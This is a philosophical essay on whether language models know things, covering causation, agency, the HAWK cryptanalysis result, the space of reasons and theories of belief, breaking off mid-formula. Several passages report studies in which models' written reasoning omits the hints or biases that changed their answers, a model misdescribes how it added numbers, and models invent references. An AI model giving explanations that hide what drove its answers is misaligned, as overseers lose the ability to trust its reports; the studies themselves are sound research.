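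The objection works better against people who infer that a chatbot knows things because it sounds as if it does. Developers build chatbots to talk as people do, so a chatbot would sound knowledgeable whether or not it knew anything, just as an actor playing a doctor sounds like a doctor. But if the actor went on to diagnose real patients correctly for years, without a script, playing a role would no longer explain the success. We would have to find out what was producing the diagnoses, and it might be that the actor had learned medicine for the part.

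### Can prediction give knowledge of causes?

In the letter's main example, a person can predict the coloured lights on a wall without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing them. Yildirim and Paul give a possible answer in their original paper. A language model has too few weights to memorise its training text, so it has to compress the text, and they speculate that compression could recover the process that generated it. One of their examples is a model that Meta researchers trained to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. Although the model had seen only sequences, a simple probe could read from its activations which amino acids touch each other in the folded protein.

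Yildirim and Paul acknowledge that there are many ways to compress the same data. For example, the shortest description of the lights on the wall is "green, yellow, red, repeat", which doesn't mention a traffic light. Compression will lead to the hidden cause only if the data are rich enough that representing the cause saves space.

Even rich data may not reveal what causes what. Suppose the person in the room can also hear the street. The traffic light is red half the time. When it is red, the street is quiet 90% of the time, and otherwise it is quiet 10% of the time. Red on the wall is then a good sign of quiet:

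P(quiet | wall red) = 0.9.

Now suppose she turns the wall red with a projector, at random times. This does nothing to the traffic light, so the street will be quiet about as often as it usually is:

P(quiet | do(wall red)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting something by intervening rather than observing it. If the colour of the wall somehow made drivers stop, she would have observed the same 90% and 10%, but the projector would quieten the street 90% of the time. Watching for longer would give her more precise percentages but wouldn't tell her which situation she was in. The argument from the traffic light is right that, to find out, she needs the projector or some further assumption about how the world works.

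But a language model's training text is not much like the wall, because it includes repair manuals, reports of drug trials and complaints about what happened when someone pressed the wrong button. A model that has to continue "I unplugged the traffic light, and the colours on the wall" will do better if it predicts that they disappeared. It has received the results of many interventions by other people, though it has made none itself. Most of us are in the same position about most causes, since hardly anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer has done an experiment on it.

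Goddu and colleagues can reply that we understand such reports because we already know from our own actions what it is to make something happen. They cite evidence from developmental psychology that children's idea of a cause grows out of their experience of their own and other people's goal-directed actions. This is evidence about how children get the idea, but it doesn't show that this is the only way to get it.

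There is experimental evidence for both sides. In 2023, Jin and colleagues published Corr2Cause, a benchmark in which models must judge whether a causal claim follows from a description of which variables are correlated. The seventeen language models they tested did little better than chance. Further training helped, but most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the questions. Those models are now old, but the results are what one would expect if the models had learned many facts about causes without learning how to work out new ones.

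*Why LLMs Can't See Cause* describes A-CBO, a procedure that consults a language model while carrying out interventions in rounds. The best models needed only eight to twelve rounds. Without further training, A-CBO matched models trained specifically for Corr2Cause. On a larger version with up to 24 variables and 18,000 test samples, it significantly outperformed them, and its advantage grew as the problems became more complex. The article compares the language model to a witness and the rest of the procedure to a jury, and credits the understanding of causation to the two together. This fits the view of Goddu and colleagues that prediction isn't enough, and it suggests that a larger system containing the same model can supply what is missing.

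In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues ran a more direct test by studying what a system can learn about experiments without doing one. They trained networks to imitate records of an expert who first experimented to find out what affected what, and then used the result to reach a goal. During training, the networks only predicted the expert's next action. When the researchers let them act, the networks experimented for themselves and used causal links that had never occurred in the training data.

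If the networks grasped what it is to make something happen, they did so only once they could act, so the letter's claim that knowledge of causes requires action could be right. But they could act successfully only because of what they had learned from prediction. A system trained on text alone might therefore be one step away from causal knowledge, which is a much smaller gap than the one between a map and a traveller.

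The letter also objects to the name "instrumental knowledge", which psychologists use for what an animal learns when it discovers how its actions affect outcomes, as when a rat finds that pressing a lever brings food. The objection is fair as a point about terminology, but the psychologists' usage also suggests a standard that some AI systems could meet. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a numerical reward that depends on the result, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Computer scientists took the idea partly from studies of animal learning, and developers now use it to train language models to solve problems, write software and operate other programs. If these models' outputs are actions, which Goddu and colleagues deny, then the models learn from the connection between their actions and the outcomes.

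### Does a language model do anything?

Goddu and colleagues conclude that language models "do not really do anything at all". Engineers call some of these systems "agents", but they use the word too broadly for this to be evidence against that conclusion. Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) quotes a standard textbook that describes the whole field of AI as the study of agents that perceive and act. By that definition, a thermostat that senses the temperature and switches on the heating could be an agent.

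Philosophers have proposed stricter definitions of agency. Patrick Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, because they learn to produce outputs that bring about good results in their surroundings. He thinks some of them can even act for reasons, in a modest sense, if they use a model of their environment to predict and compare the results of different actions. A base model that has only learned to predict text would not qualify on these grounds, because the next word in the corpus was the same whatever it predicted, so its training did not depend on the effects of its predictions.

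In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung describes agency along five dimensions instead of drawing a single line between agents and everything else. The dimensions are how goal-directed a system is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan, and whether it acts for reasons. A base model scores low on nearly all of these. A system that spends hours repairing a large program, running its own tests and changing its approach when they fail, scores much higher on planning, goal-directedness and effects on the world. It scores lower on autonomy, as a junior employee would, if someone else chose the task and can stop it at any time.

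List asks whether we can explain a system well by treating it as an agent. He takes this idea from Daniel Dennett but modifies it because he thinks Dennett makes agency depend too much on the interpreter. For List, an intentional agent is something that can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Suppose a system can't open a file, looks for a copy, finds none and rebuilds the contents from an old backup. We could describe this as a long series of token predictions, but only the goal explains why the steps belong together. List also rejects the objection that such a system contains only mechanisms because, as Dennett pointed out, we are made of cells that are mindless mechanisms too.

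Gomes and Shyam (2024) argue similarly in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* that the slogan "LLMs can only predict next-tokens" implies no fundamental limit on cognition. A person who can communicate only by typing produces only keystrokes, but can still use them to book a flight.

A model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so it no longer learns from its actions as it did in training. This possible difficulty doesn't seem serious, because someone who could form no new lasting memories would still act on what she had learned earlier. The model can also respond to results that appear in its working text, such as an error message from a test it has just run.

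On all three accounts, the claim that no language model does anything is too strong. But these accounts require little for agency, and meeting their requirements doesn't make something a knower. A chess program that looks ahead twelve moves might act for reasons in Butlin's sense, yet many people would hesitate to say that it knows its queen is in danger. List mentions that Luciano Floridi regards current AI as a new form of agency without any human-like intelligence. Goddu and colleagues could accept this and drop the claim that models do nothing, while still holding that models do nothing for ends of their own.

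### Does a knower have to care?

The demand that an agent have ends of its own goes back decades. In 1979 John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". He was discussing programs for understanding stories, and he argued that a reader can't follow a story about guilt or humiliation without appreciating what is at stake for the characters, which only someone whose own life matters to her can do.

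Brian Cantwell Smith developed this thought in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which Goddu and colleagues cite when they say that a chatbot's answers are true and relevant only by our standards. Smith distinguishes reckoning, which is calculation and pattern detection, from judgment, which is deliberation that is accountable to the world. He accepts that computers are extraordinarily good at reckoning. But a harbour pilot whose chart shows deep water stops trusting it when he feels the keel scrape on sand, because he cares about the channel itself. A system that only reckons has nothing except its representations, so it can't care whether they match anything. Smith doesn't rule out machines with judgment, but he sees no sign that better reckoning will produce it.

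We can observe some of what Smith asks for. A programming agent that predicts that its code will work, runs it and gets an error may abandon its prediction and change the code. It has put the result ahead of its expectation, much as the pilot did with the chart. If judgment means doing this reliably, tests can measure how much of it a model has. Smith could object that the agent does this only because its developers rewarded working code. But the pilot's teachers trained him too, and he would have failed his exams if he had trusted the chart over the keel.

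If caring means something more than this, it is less clear why knowledge should require it. A bored customs official may know hundreds of tariff codes without caring whether they are right. Haugeland's defenders can reply that she cares about something, such as her salary or getting home on time, and that nobody could be indifferent to everything and still have a view of the world. That may be true of people, but the defenders would still have to explain how caring about something unconnected with a tariff code turns a stored code into a known one. The argument is stronger for the kind of understanding Haugeland had in mind, because a reader who has never feared losing anything would plausibly miss something in a story about grief.

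Goddu and colleagues cite Roli and colleagues for the claim that language models are not agents. *How organisms come to know the world* (2022) argues that an organism has goals because it has to keep itself in existence. Its parts produce and maintain one another, and it dies if they stop. Roli and colleagues also argue that an algorithm works within possibilities that its design has already fixed, whereas organisms can find uses for things that nobody could have listed in advance. A screwdriver, for example, is made to turn screws, but people also use it to open paint tins, prop up windows and reach behind radiators.

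A sufficiently inventive machine would count against the claim about new uses, but not against the claim about self-maintenance, which doesn't depend on performance. A language model has nothing to lose by giving a wrong answer and doesn't need to answer anything to stay in existence. That does make it different from even a worm. But knowing something doesn't always help an organism survive, and people go on knowing things after they have stopped wanting to live. Roli and colleagues may have explained why knowledge first appeared in living things, but they would need another argument to show that it can't occur anywhere else.

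Contact with the world may matter as well as having something at stake. In *An Unconventional Look at AI*, the philosopher Nancy Salay considers a program that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. The program responds to pixels, and for it there are no cats or dogs. She argues that a system can learn what symbols represent only by interacting with individual objects for long enough to see situations unfold, as a child does with balls. In her view, we see cats even though the cells in our retinas respond only to light, because perception belongs to the whole animal, just as driving down a road is something a whole car does rather than any of its parts.

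That answer is reasonable, but it has to apply to AI systems as well. A picture classifier is a part, so the fair comparison is with the largest system it belongs to. Salay's conclusion is also conditional, since she says that systems capable of sustained interaction with objects could learn responses to increasingly abstract properties. Interacting with physical objects is difficult for a language model, which usually gets only words or images of them. But a programming agent can interact directly with software, because it can edit a file and later run the program to see the effects of the change. Mathematical objects may also be easier than physical ones, since people can't physically interact with them either.

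### Who discovered the flaw in HAWK?

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, in which someone signs a message with a private key and anyone can check the signature with a public one. It was a candidate to become a US standard for signatures that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the strength reduces the number of steps to roughly its square root. The attack came from Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that worked on the problem with one researcher for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000.

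HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the attack exploits a previously unknown symmetry in HAWK's lattice. It recovers the key of HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme set as a challenge, in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The model also made an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, 200 to 800 times faster by removing a guessing step from an existing method, though the attack is still impractical. Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition.

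People described the discovery in different ways. Anthropic's summary says that its researchers discovered the attacks "using Claude Mythos Preview", as one would describe a discovery made with a telescope. SC Media's headline credits the model with the discovery. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, calls both results "outputs of Claude Mythos", which is neutral. What each party contributed is relevant to who discovered the attacks, but the wording can't settle the question.

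The researchers supplied the aims. Willison (2026) quotes some of the prompts that Anthropic published, including a complaint that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve" such problems and don't try. In another prompt, the researchers write that "we don't want to change the targets" and insist on a result worth publishing. This is good evidence for the tool reading where aims are concerned, because Anthropic's staff chose the problem, decided what would count as success, kept the work going and wanted a publication. But the prompt about targets also suggests that the model had proposed a different one, which an ordinary tool such as a telescope cannot do.

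SC Media reports that the AI did most of the research, while people directed and checked it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that one of the results was correct.

Goddu and colleagues would presumably say that the researchers made the discovery. Suppose the model finished writing out the attack at three in the morning and nobody read it until nine. On the tool reading, nobody knew at six o'clock that HAWK was weak. The computer held a correct text, like Popper's unread book of logarithms, and the discovery happened when a person understood it and had good reason to think it was right. If the checking took a month, the discovery could have come a month after the model wrote the attack. This view is consistent, and it sensibly explains why the checking mattered so much.

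The comparison with a telescope is harder to maintain. Galileo discovered the moons of Jupiter with a telescope, but he saw the points of light himself and worked out what they were. In the HAWK case, that second step seems to have happened in the model. A defender of the tool reading might do better with a comparison to evolution. It produced the lens of the eye without any knowledge of optics, so a process can arrive at an ingenious solution even if nobody involved in it knows anything.

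However, evolution took millions of years and tried an enormous number of variations, while the model had 60 hours and far too many possible attacks to search blindly. Its internal states must have carried a good deal of information about lattices and existing attacks, and that information must have guided what it tried next. Luck is also an unlikely explanation. The Hacker News describes a benchmark of 191 code-breaking tasks, on which five models each broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between six and twelve full-strength ones. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a theoretical quantum attack that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two encryption standards.

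The HAWK attack is therefore a difficulty for Roli and colleagues' claim about new uses, since the model found a use for a symmetry that human experts had missed. They could reply that people had already defined the problem it was working on. The attack doesn't affect their claim about self-maintenance, or Haugeland's about caring, because nothing in the case suggests that the model cared whether HAWK was secure.

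A doctoral student could have done the model's part. Her supervisor would give her a problem she thought was hopeless, refuse to let her change it and tell her to keep trying. She would find the symmetry, and two colleagues would spend a month checking her work. Everyone would say that she had discovered the flaw, even though her supervisor chose the problem and she cared about it only as a way to get her degree. So setting the aims and doing the checking can't be what makes the researchers the discoverers. Goddu and colleagues have to say that the student knew what she had found and the model did not. If her colleagues doubted that she knew, they would ask her why the attack worked and see how she answered their objections.

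## Does knowing require being able to give and answer for reasons?

We often find out whether a student knows that her attack works by asking her why it does. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars thought that being able to answer such questions was essential to knowledge. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he wrote that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than to describe it empirically. John McDowell, in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, reads this as a version of the view that knowledge is justified true belief, with a demanding condition on justification. Someone who knows that a tie is green doesn't have to say so, but she must be entitled to say it and be aware of what entitles her. She might point out, for instance, that she is looking at the tie in daylight. A reliabilist would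 require only that her eyesight is good, whether or not she is aware of it.

### Thermometers and parrots

A good thermometer reads 20 degrees when the room is at 20 degrees. A person who says that it is 20 degrees also rules out ice in the flower vase, gives other people a reason to take their coats off, and can expect them to object if they are cold. If somebody notices that the sun has been shining directly on the thermometer, she takes back what she said. The thermometer can't do this. It reads 20 for as long as the sun keeps it at 20, and people have to decide whether to trust it.

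Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, asks how a parrot that reliably squawks "that's red" at red things differs from a person who makes the same noise in the same circumstances (quoted in Wanderer's *Parrots*). His answer is that the person has made a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons. She has committed herself to whatever she can't consistently deny after saying "that's red." In an example from *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), someone who claims that Paris is the capital of France is committed to France's being a sovereign country and to Paris's being a city in France.

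She also needs to be entitled to her claim, for instance because she saw it herself or heard it from someone trustworthy. Other people keep track of what she is committed and entitled to, and she can lose the entitlement if someone raises a good objection. A speaker can also claim more than she is entitled to. If a doctor who has read one small trial says that a drug works, her patients may treat the matter as settled and rely on it. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies this idea to language models, which can sound more confident than their evidence warrants, and points out that nobody will hold the model accountable for the conclusions readers draw.

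Brandom requires less of a knower than Sellars did. Sellars thought that someone who sees that a tie is green must be aware of being a reliable judge of colours. Brandom thinks this would turn seeing into a kind of inference, so he requires only that someone else, a "scorekeeper", can vouch for her reliability. McDowell objects that her awareness of her own reliability can support what she sees without being a premise that she reasons from. If Brandom is right, a chatbot wouldn't have to vouch for its own reliability about geography as long as its users could. It would still have to be able to commit itself to a claim.

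Unlike the parrot, a language model can add that the red thing is coloured, deny that it is green, and say what would count as evidence that it had made a mistake. Mirco Sambrotta argues in *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* (2025) that this doesn't make it a participant in giving and asking for reasons, because acting in accordance with a rule is different from following one. A ball that rolls along the correct side of the road, for example, is not obeying the traffic laws. In *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, Sambrotta (2026) accepts that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted. He calls these outputs simulations of assertion, because nobody undertakes the commitments that assertion involves. Adults who correct a child treat her as having committed herself to something and as answerable for it, whereas training a model,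 even on human feedback, only adjusts it to statistical patterns in how words go together.

The last point may not help Sambrotta. In his earlier article *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There* (2023), he followed Wittgenstein in holding that whether someone is following a rule doesn't depend on what is inside them. A teacher can tell that a pupil has learned to continue a series of numbers without knowing anything about the pupil's brain. But if the mechanism inside the pupil is irrelevant, a statistical mechanism inside a model can't show that the model isn't following rules. Sambrotta's argument has to rest on the other difference, that people treat a child, but not a model, as answerable.

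Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from Brandom. They think his theory suits language models well, because it explains meaning through norms and inferences and can stay neutral about whether there is a mind behind the words. In their view, training on human ratings gives models a connection to norms. They combine this with a consensus theory of truth for models, which is a serious drawback in a dispute about knowledge. Raters can approve of a false answer, and saying that the model didn't know requires a notion of truth that doesn't depend on their approval.

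### Animals and infants

A one-year-old watches her father hide a ball under a cushion, crawls over and lifts the cushion. Most people would say she knew where the ball was, though she couldn't justify anything. Sellars's account seems to imply that she didn't know, since he held that all awareness of facts depends on language.

McDowell thinks Sellars's followers can admit that she knows. An animal that runs from a predator is responding to a real reason to run. But it can't respond to that reason *as* a reason, because that would involve stepping back and asking whether it ought to run. McDowell thinks language makes this possible, since someone who can say how things are can also ask what follows. He would therefore credit the animal with knowledge, but of a kind that Sellars's remark doesn't cover.

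Ernest Sosa distinguishes animal knowledge from a higher grade, reflective knowledge. He compares a belief to an archer's shot, which is accurate if it hits the target and apt if it hits because of the archer's skill. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate but not apt. Animal knowledge is apt belief, meaning belief that is true because of the believer's competence. Reflective knowledge also requires the believer to have a well-founded view of that competence, like an archer who can tell which shots are within her range.

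Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, draws a similar distinction but is stricter, holding that only reflective justification produces knowledge. A person with reflective knowledge understands on what basis a claim counts as true. If she can't judge a claim herself, she assesses the reliability of its source, and she has a duty to do these things in her own field. Hila argues that language models lack this kind of justification and only transmit information that people have already justified. That describes a chatbot's answer about Koraku-en quite well, but not the attack on HAWK, which nobody had justified before the model produced it. People justified it afterwards, and they needed the model's work to do so.

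Whichever version we prefer, an inability to answer for reasons would at most rule out the higher grade of knowledge. To conclude that models know nothing, a critic also has to show that they lack the lower grade. McDowell credits animals with the lower grade because we understand their behaviour through what they want and what they are aware of, so a critic could say that a chatbot wants nothing and is aware of nothing. But that argument depends on whether a model is an agent, and no longer on whether it can answer for reasons. Models are also an odd case for a theory with two grades, because they can discuss reasons, which babies and dogs can't, but may lack the wants that babies and dogs clearly have.

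### What happens to the evidence in training

Kelly argues that language models lose the connection between a claim and the particular evidence for it, which even a forgetful person might be expected to have. Millions of training passages adjust the same weights, which store patterns that recur across the passages but not which passage supported which claim. When asked for a source, the model can still produce one, because it has also learned what references look like. The author, journal and year may all be plausible even if the article doesn't exist. In Kelly's terms, the model can reconstruct the form of pointing to evidence without preserving the function. A more capable model will get more references right, but Kelly argues that better prediction alone can't turn an output into something based on evidence.

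This is a good explanation of why models invent references, but a less convincing argument that they don't know things, because people lose their evidence too. Hardly anyone can say where they learned that Vienna is the capital of Austria. Albert, the quiz contestant who gave the correct date of Queen Elizabeth's death while thinking he was guessing, had forgotten that he ever learned it. Epistemologists call this the problem of forgotten evidence, and many conclude that people in this position still know.

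Kelly could reply that a person once had the evidence and accepted it as evidence, whereas a training passage merely changes the model. That difference is real for someone who weighed up two history books and later forgot them both, but smaller for a child who picked up the names of capital cities from a placemat.

The loss is also less complete than Kelly suggests. If most texts that mention a claim also mention its source, the link between claim and source is itself a recurring pattern, which training will tend to preserve. A model can attribute "To be, or not to be" to *Hamlet* for the same reason it can complete the line. The argument applies best to claims with obscure sources, such as a rainfall figure from a single local newspaper.

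Many chatbots can now search for sources. The system finds a web page about Koraku-en, adds its text to the conversation, and gives an answer with a link. The user can then open and check the particular evidence behind the answer. Kelly's conclusion was about gains in predictive ability, but search connects an answer to evidence without any such gain. So a network lacks this connection when it answers from its weights alone, but a larger system that contains the network can have it.

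But a link next to an answer doesn't show that the answer came from the linked page. Epistemologists say that a belief must be *based* on the evidence for it, and call this the basing relation. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) gives the example of a student who ignores the teacher's sound explanation and happens to answer correctly. She doesn't know the answer, even though a good justification was available to her.

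We could test a chatbot for this by secretly replacing the page with one that puts the garden in Kyoto. If the chatbot still answered "Okayama" and linked to the page, its answer would not be based on the page it cited. If it answered "Kyoto", its answer would depend on the page, though perhaps too heavily. A well-informed person would say that the page contradicts what she had always heard and look for another page.

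### Do models' stated reasons explain their answers?

The same question arises when a model explains itself without citing a source. Chacón Sartori asked Claude Opus 4.5 to speed up ten small programs, and used GPT-5.2 to check the results. In each round, the model looked at measurements of a program, proposed why it was slow, and chose one of twelve changes. Its changes helped about 72% of the time, but only 41% of its explanations were accurate, meaning that the measurement named in the explanation changed as predicted. In one case, it correctly recommended processing several numbers at once, but wrongly predicted that this would help by reducing how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory.

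In a second task, the model adjusted the training of a small image-recognition network, using much more informative measurements. The pattern was reversed, with about 90% of its explanations accurate but only 60% of its changes helpful. Chacón Sartori concludes that the basing relation is missing in both tasks, since the model succeeded without sound explanations in the first and gave sound explanations that didn't lead to success in the second. He calls the model an "anti-craftsman" because it always has an explanation, unlike a master carver, who knows where to strike the chisel but can't explain it.

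The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a correct one, but the explanations may still have influenced what the model did. A false belief can be a reason for acting, as when Columbus sailed west because he thought Asia was much nearer than it is. Likewise, a doctor can choose a treatment that fails because of a diagnosis that was correct. To find out whether a stated reason influenced a model, researchers have to know what did influence it, and the easiest way is to introduce the cause themselves.

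In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models several multiple-choice questions with worked answers, arranged so that the right answer was always (A), and then asked a new question. The models leaned towards (A) even when it was wrong, which lowered their accuracy. In their step-by-step explanations, the models gave other reasons for (A) and almost never mentioned the pattern.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason in writing before they answer. They added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the option in the hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. DeepSeek R1 mentioned it about 39% of the time. These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the test shows that a model can write out pages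 of reasoning without mentioning what changed its answer.

Researchers can also compare a model's explanation with its internal workings. In a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, they asked the model to add 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as taught in school. Kelly also cites evidence that models sometimes represent the correct answer internally before they write the steps that supposedly lead to it.

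People also give false accounts of their reasons. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. If giving a false account always ruled out knowledge, people would know much less than we think.

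The comparison is limited because the shoppers didn't know anything about the stockings either. They wrongly thought one pair was better. The models that leaned towards (A) were in the same situation, since they gave reasons for an answer that had a different cause. In the addition example, though, carrying the 1 is a good justification for saying that 36 and 59 make 95, even if the network got there another way. Similarly, many people know by heart that seven eights are 56, but would prove it to a doubter by adding up eights.

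So it matters what we want reasons for. On Brandom's view, a speaker is entitled to a claim if she can defend it when someone challenges her, and a defence she thinks of afterwards may be enough. An explanation that misdescribes how a model reached its answer is then no obstacle, as long as it is a good one. The cryptographers who spent nearly a month checking one of Anthropic's results didn't need to find out what had happened inside the model. But someone who thinks knowledge must be based on reasons will want to know whether the model's answer depended on them at all. The evidence suggests that it sometimes doesn't. For long problems, the answer probably has to depend on the written steps in some way, because a transformer can't do all the work in a single pass. That would still leave open whether the steps serve as reasons or only store intermediate results.

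### Taking back a claim

Someone who withdraws a claim should also stop relying on it and not repeat it later. If Bob admits that Burundi is not north of Rwanda, he should stop recommending the northern road to it, and he shouldn't tell Alice next week that Burundi is north of Rwanda.

Chatbots readily apologise and correct themselves. Their tendency to give way under pressure is a separate problem. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) examined what withdrawing a claim involves by treating one of Claude Sonnet's answers as a set of commitments. He asked the model to restate its position in morally loaded terms, then to suppose that researchers had found something incompatible with one of its optimistic premises. The model remained coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". Because this is a close reading of a single answer,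 it is more useful for identifying what to look for than for estimating how often it happens.

A model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so a correction exists only in the text of the conversation. If Alice persuades a chatbot that it is wrong about Burundi, and Bob opens a new conversation a minute later, he will get the original mistake. This is a reason to doubt that the chatbot has withdrawn its claim, since we would not say that a person had withdrawn a claim if she kept making it to everyone else.

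Developers can give a chatbot a store of notes that carries over from one conversation to the next. A study of promises suggests that such notes help models keep track of their commitments, though promising is not the same as asserting. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) put models in a simulated workplace chat where they had made promises. Normally, only the person who received a promise can release someone from it. Smaller models kept their promises even after that person had released them. Larger models, and models that reasoned before answering, dropped their promises when anyone told them to. Nearly all the models took up a promise again if a bystander told them to. Telling the models who could release them stopped them from dropping promises when the wrong person told them to. To stop bystanders from reinstating promises, the models also needed a record of each promise's status,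 which they could keep themselves.

The messages in that workplace were scripted, and real colleagues' messages are messier. But the models failed by losing track of who was owed what, and an instruction and a written record fixed much of the problem. These particular failures therefore don't seem to prove that a model is the kind of thing that can't have commitments.

### Does a community decide who can make a commitment?

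Brandom thinks of commitments and entitlements as statuses that people give one another, much as players can make a pile of coats into a goalpost. If a model lacks only such a status, nothing need be wrong with its network or training, because people just haven't given it the status. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues along these lines that any machine able to take part in the exchange of reasons can have a place in Sellars's space of reasons, however complex its neural network.

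At the moment, people mostly hold someone else responsible for what a chatbot says. If an airline's chatbot quotes the wrong fare, the customer complains to the airline. Sambrotta considers the idea that a chatbot asserts things on behalf of someone such as the airline, but rejects it because in most conversations nobody clearly vouches for the content. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes models as supplying moves in a conversation for people to assess, without themselves keeping score of what each speaker is committed to. This is at least incomplete as a description of behaviour, because a chatbot can read a long argument between two people, list what each has committed himself to and point out where one has contradicted himself. But nobody has to change his own score because a chatbot objected.

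We can't turn a thermometer into a knower by agreeing to hold it responsible, so a knower must be able to respond to being held responsible. Sambrotta proposed in 2023 that a knower must be teachable through sanctions for its mistakes. Training with rewards appears to meet this requirement, but he replies that today's machines can't appreciate a punishment as a punishment, because they can't suffer. He leaves open that future systems might be responsible. The requirement seems too strong, since a company can't suffer either and we still hold it to its word. He could answer that a fine works because it hurts the people who own and run the company. That would explain why sanctions work on those people, but we would still need a reason to think that a system that corrects its mistakes without suffering isn't answering for its mistakes.

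It would also be strange if knowledge depended on whether other people grant someone a status. Courts in many slave-owning societies refused to hear enslaved people testify against their owners. An enslaved woman who saw a murder knew who had done it, whether or not anybody would accept her word or ask for her reasons. Brandom's defenders will say that the courts wronged her, because she could make a claim and answer for it. That is surely right, but then her knowledge depended on what she could do, not on what the community would recognise.

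The same must apply to a chatbot. If knowing requires only the ability to defend a claim, to give it up if it doesn't survive an objection and to remember having done so, then whether people accept a chatbot as a speaker doesn't determine whether it knows anything. A chatbot that tells Alice one thing and Bob the opposite, and can't connect the two conversations, would fail this requirement even in a community that was eager to believe it.

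## Are a model's states stable enough to be beliefs, and whose beliefs would they be?

A chatbot that tells Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and tells Bob that it is north, may believe neither claim. If it has no beliefs, it knows nothing according to both the traditional analysis of knowledge and reliabilism, however many of its answers are true. But philosophers disagree about what a belief is, so whether a model has beliefs may depend on the theory.

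### Three theories of belief

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, think a belief is an internal state that represents the world as being a certain way and plays the right causal role. If Alice believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda, something in her head represents this, and it combines with her other beliefs and desires to send her south from Rwanda when she wants to reach Burundi. A model with the same belief would need a state that has that content and guides its output in a similar way across many tasks.

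Dispositionalists think that to believe something is to be disposed to behave as if it were true. If Alice believes that Burundi is to the south, she would drive south to get there, correct a map that put it in the north, and be surprised by a road sign pointing the other way. A chatbot can't drive, but it can plan a route or find the mistake in a map. On this view, belief requires a pattern of such responses across many different situations, not a particular state inside the model, so one correct quiz answer is only weak evidence of belief.

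Interpretationists, including Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, think that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well enough, a test that List adapts to identify agents. On this theory, beliefs and desires explain behaviour only together. Alice's belief about Burundi would lead her to go south if she wanted to get there, but north if she wanted to avoid it. A model would therefore need something like goals to have beliefs.

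Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models have internal representations, but they consider it an open question whether models have beliefs. Programming agents are striking evidence that they do, because it is natural to explain an agent's actions by its goals and its beliefs about the code. But these agents usually start each session with no memory of the last, and their behaviour comes from a mixture of early training, later training and instructions, which may not add up to one coherent set of desires.

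Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, and it is hard to call a state a belief if it guides behaviour under one wording but not another. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs. Or perhaps the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes.

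A state can also be too stable to be a belief. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that someone believes a thing only if she can give it up when she meets strong evidence against it. A model's weights don't change after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still learn from what it reads during a conversation, but they allow that Helton's argument might rule out beliefs stored in the weights but not beliefs in the activations. That would be odd, because the weights retain Burundi's location from one day to the next and yet would contain no belief about it.

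### Four conditions for a belief inside a model

Economists have a neat way of finding out how confident someone is. They ask her for a probability x that some claim is true, and promise to pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her real degree of belief is p, she can expect to receive

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²).

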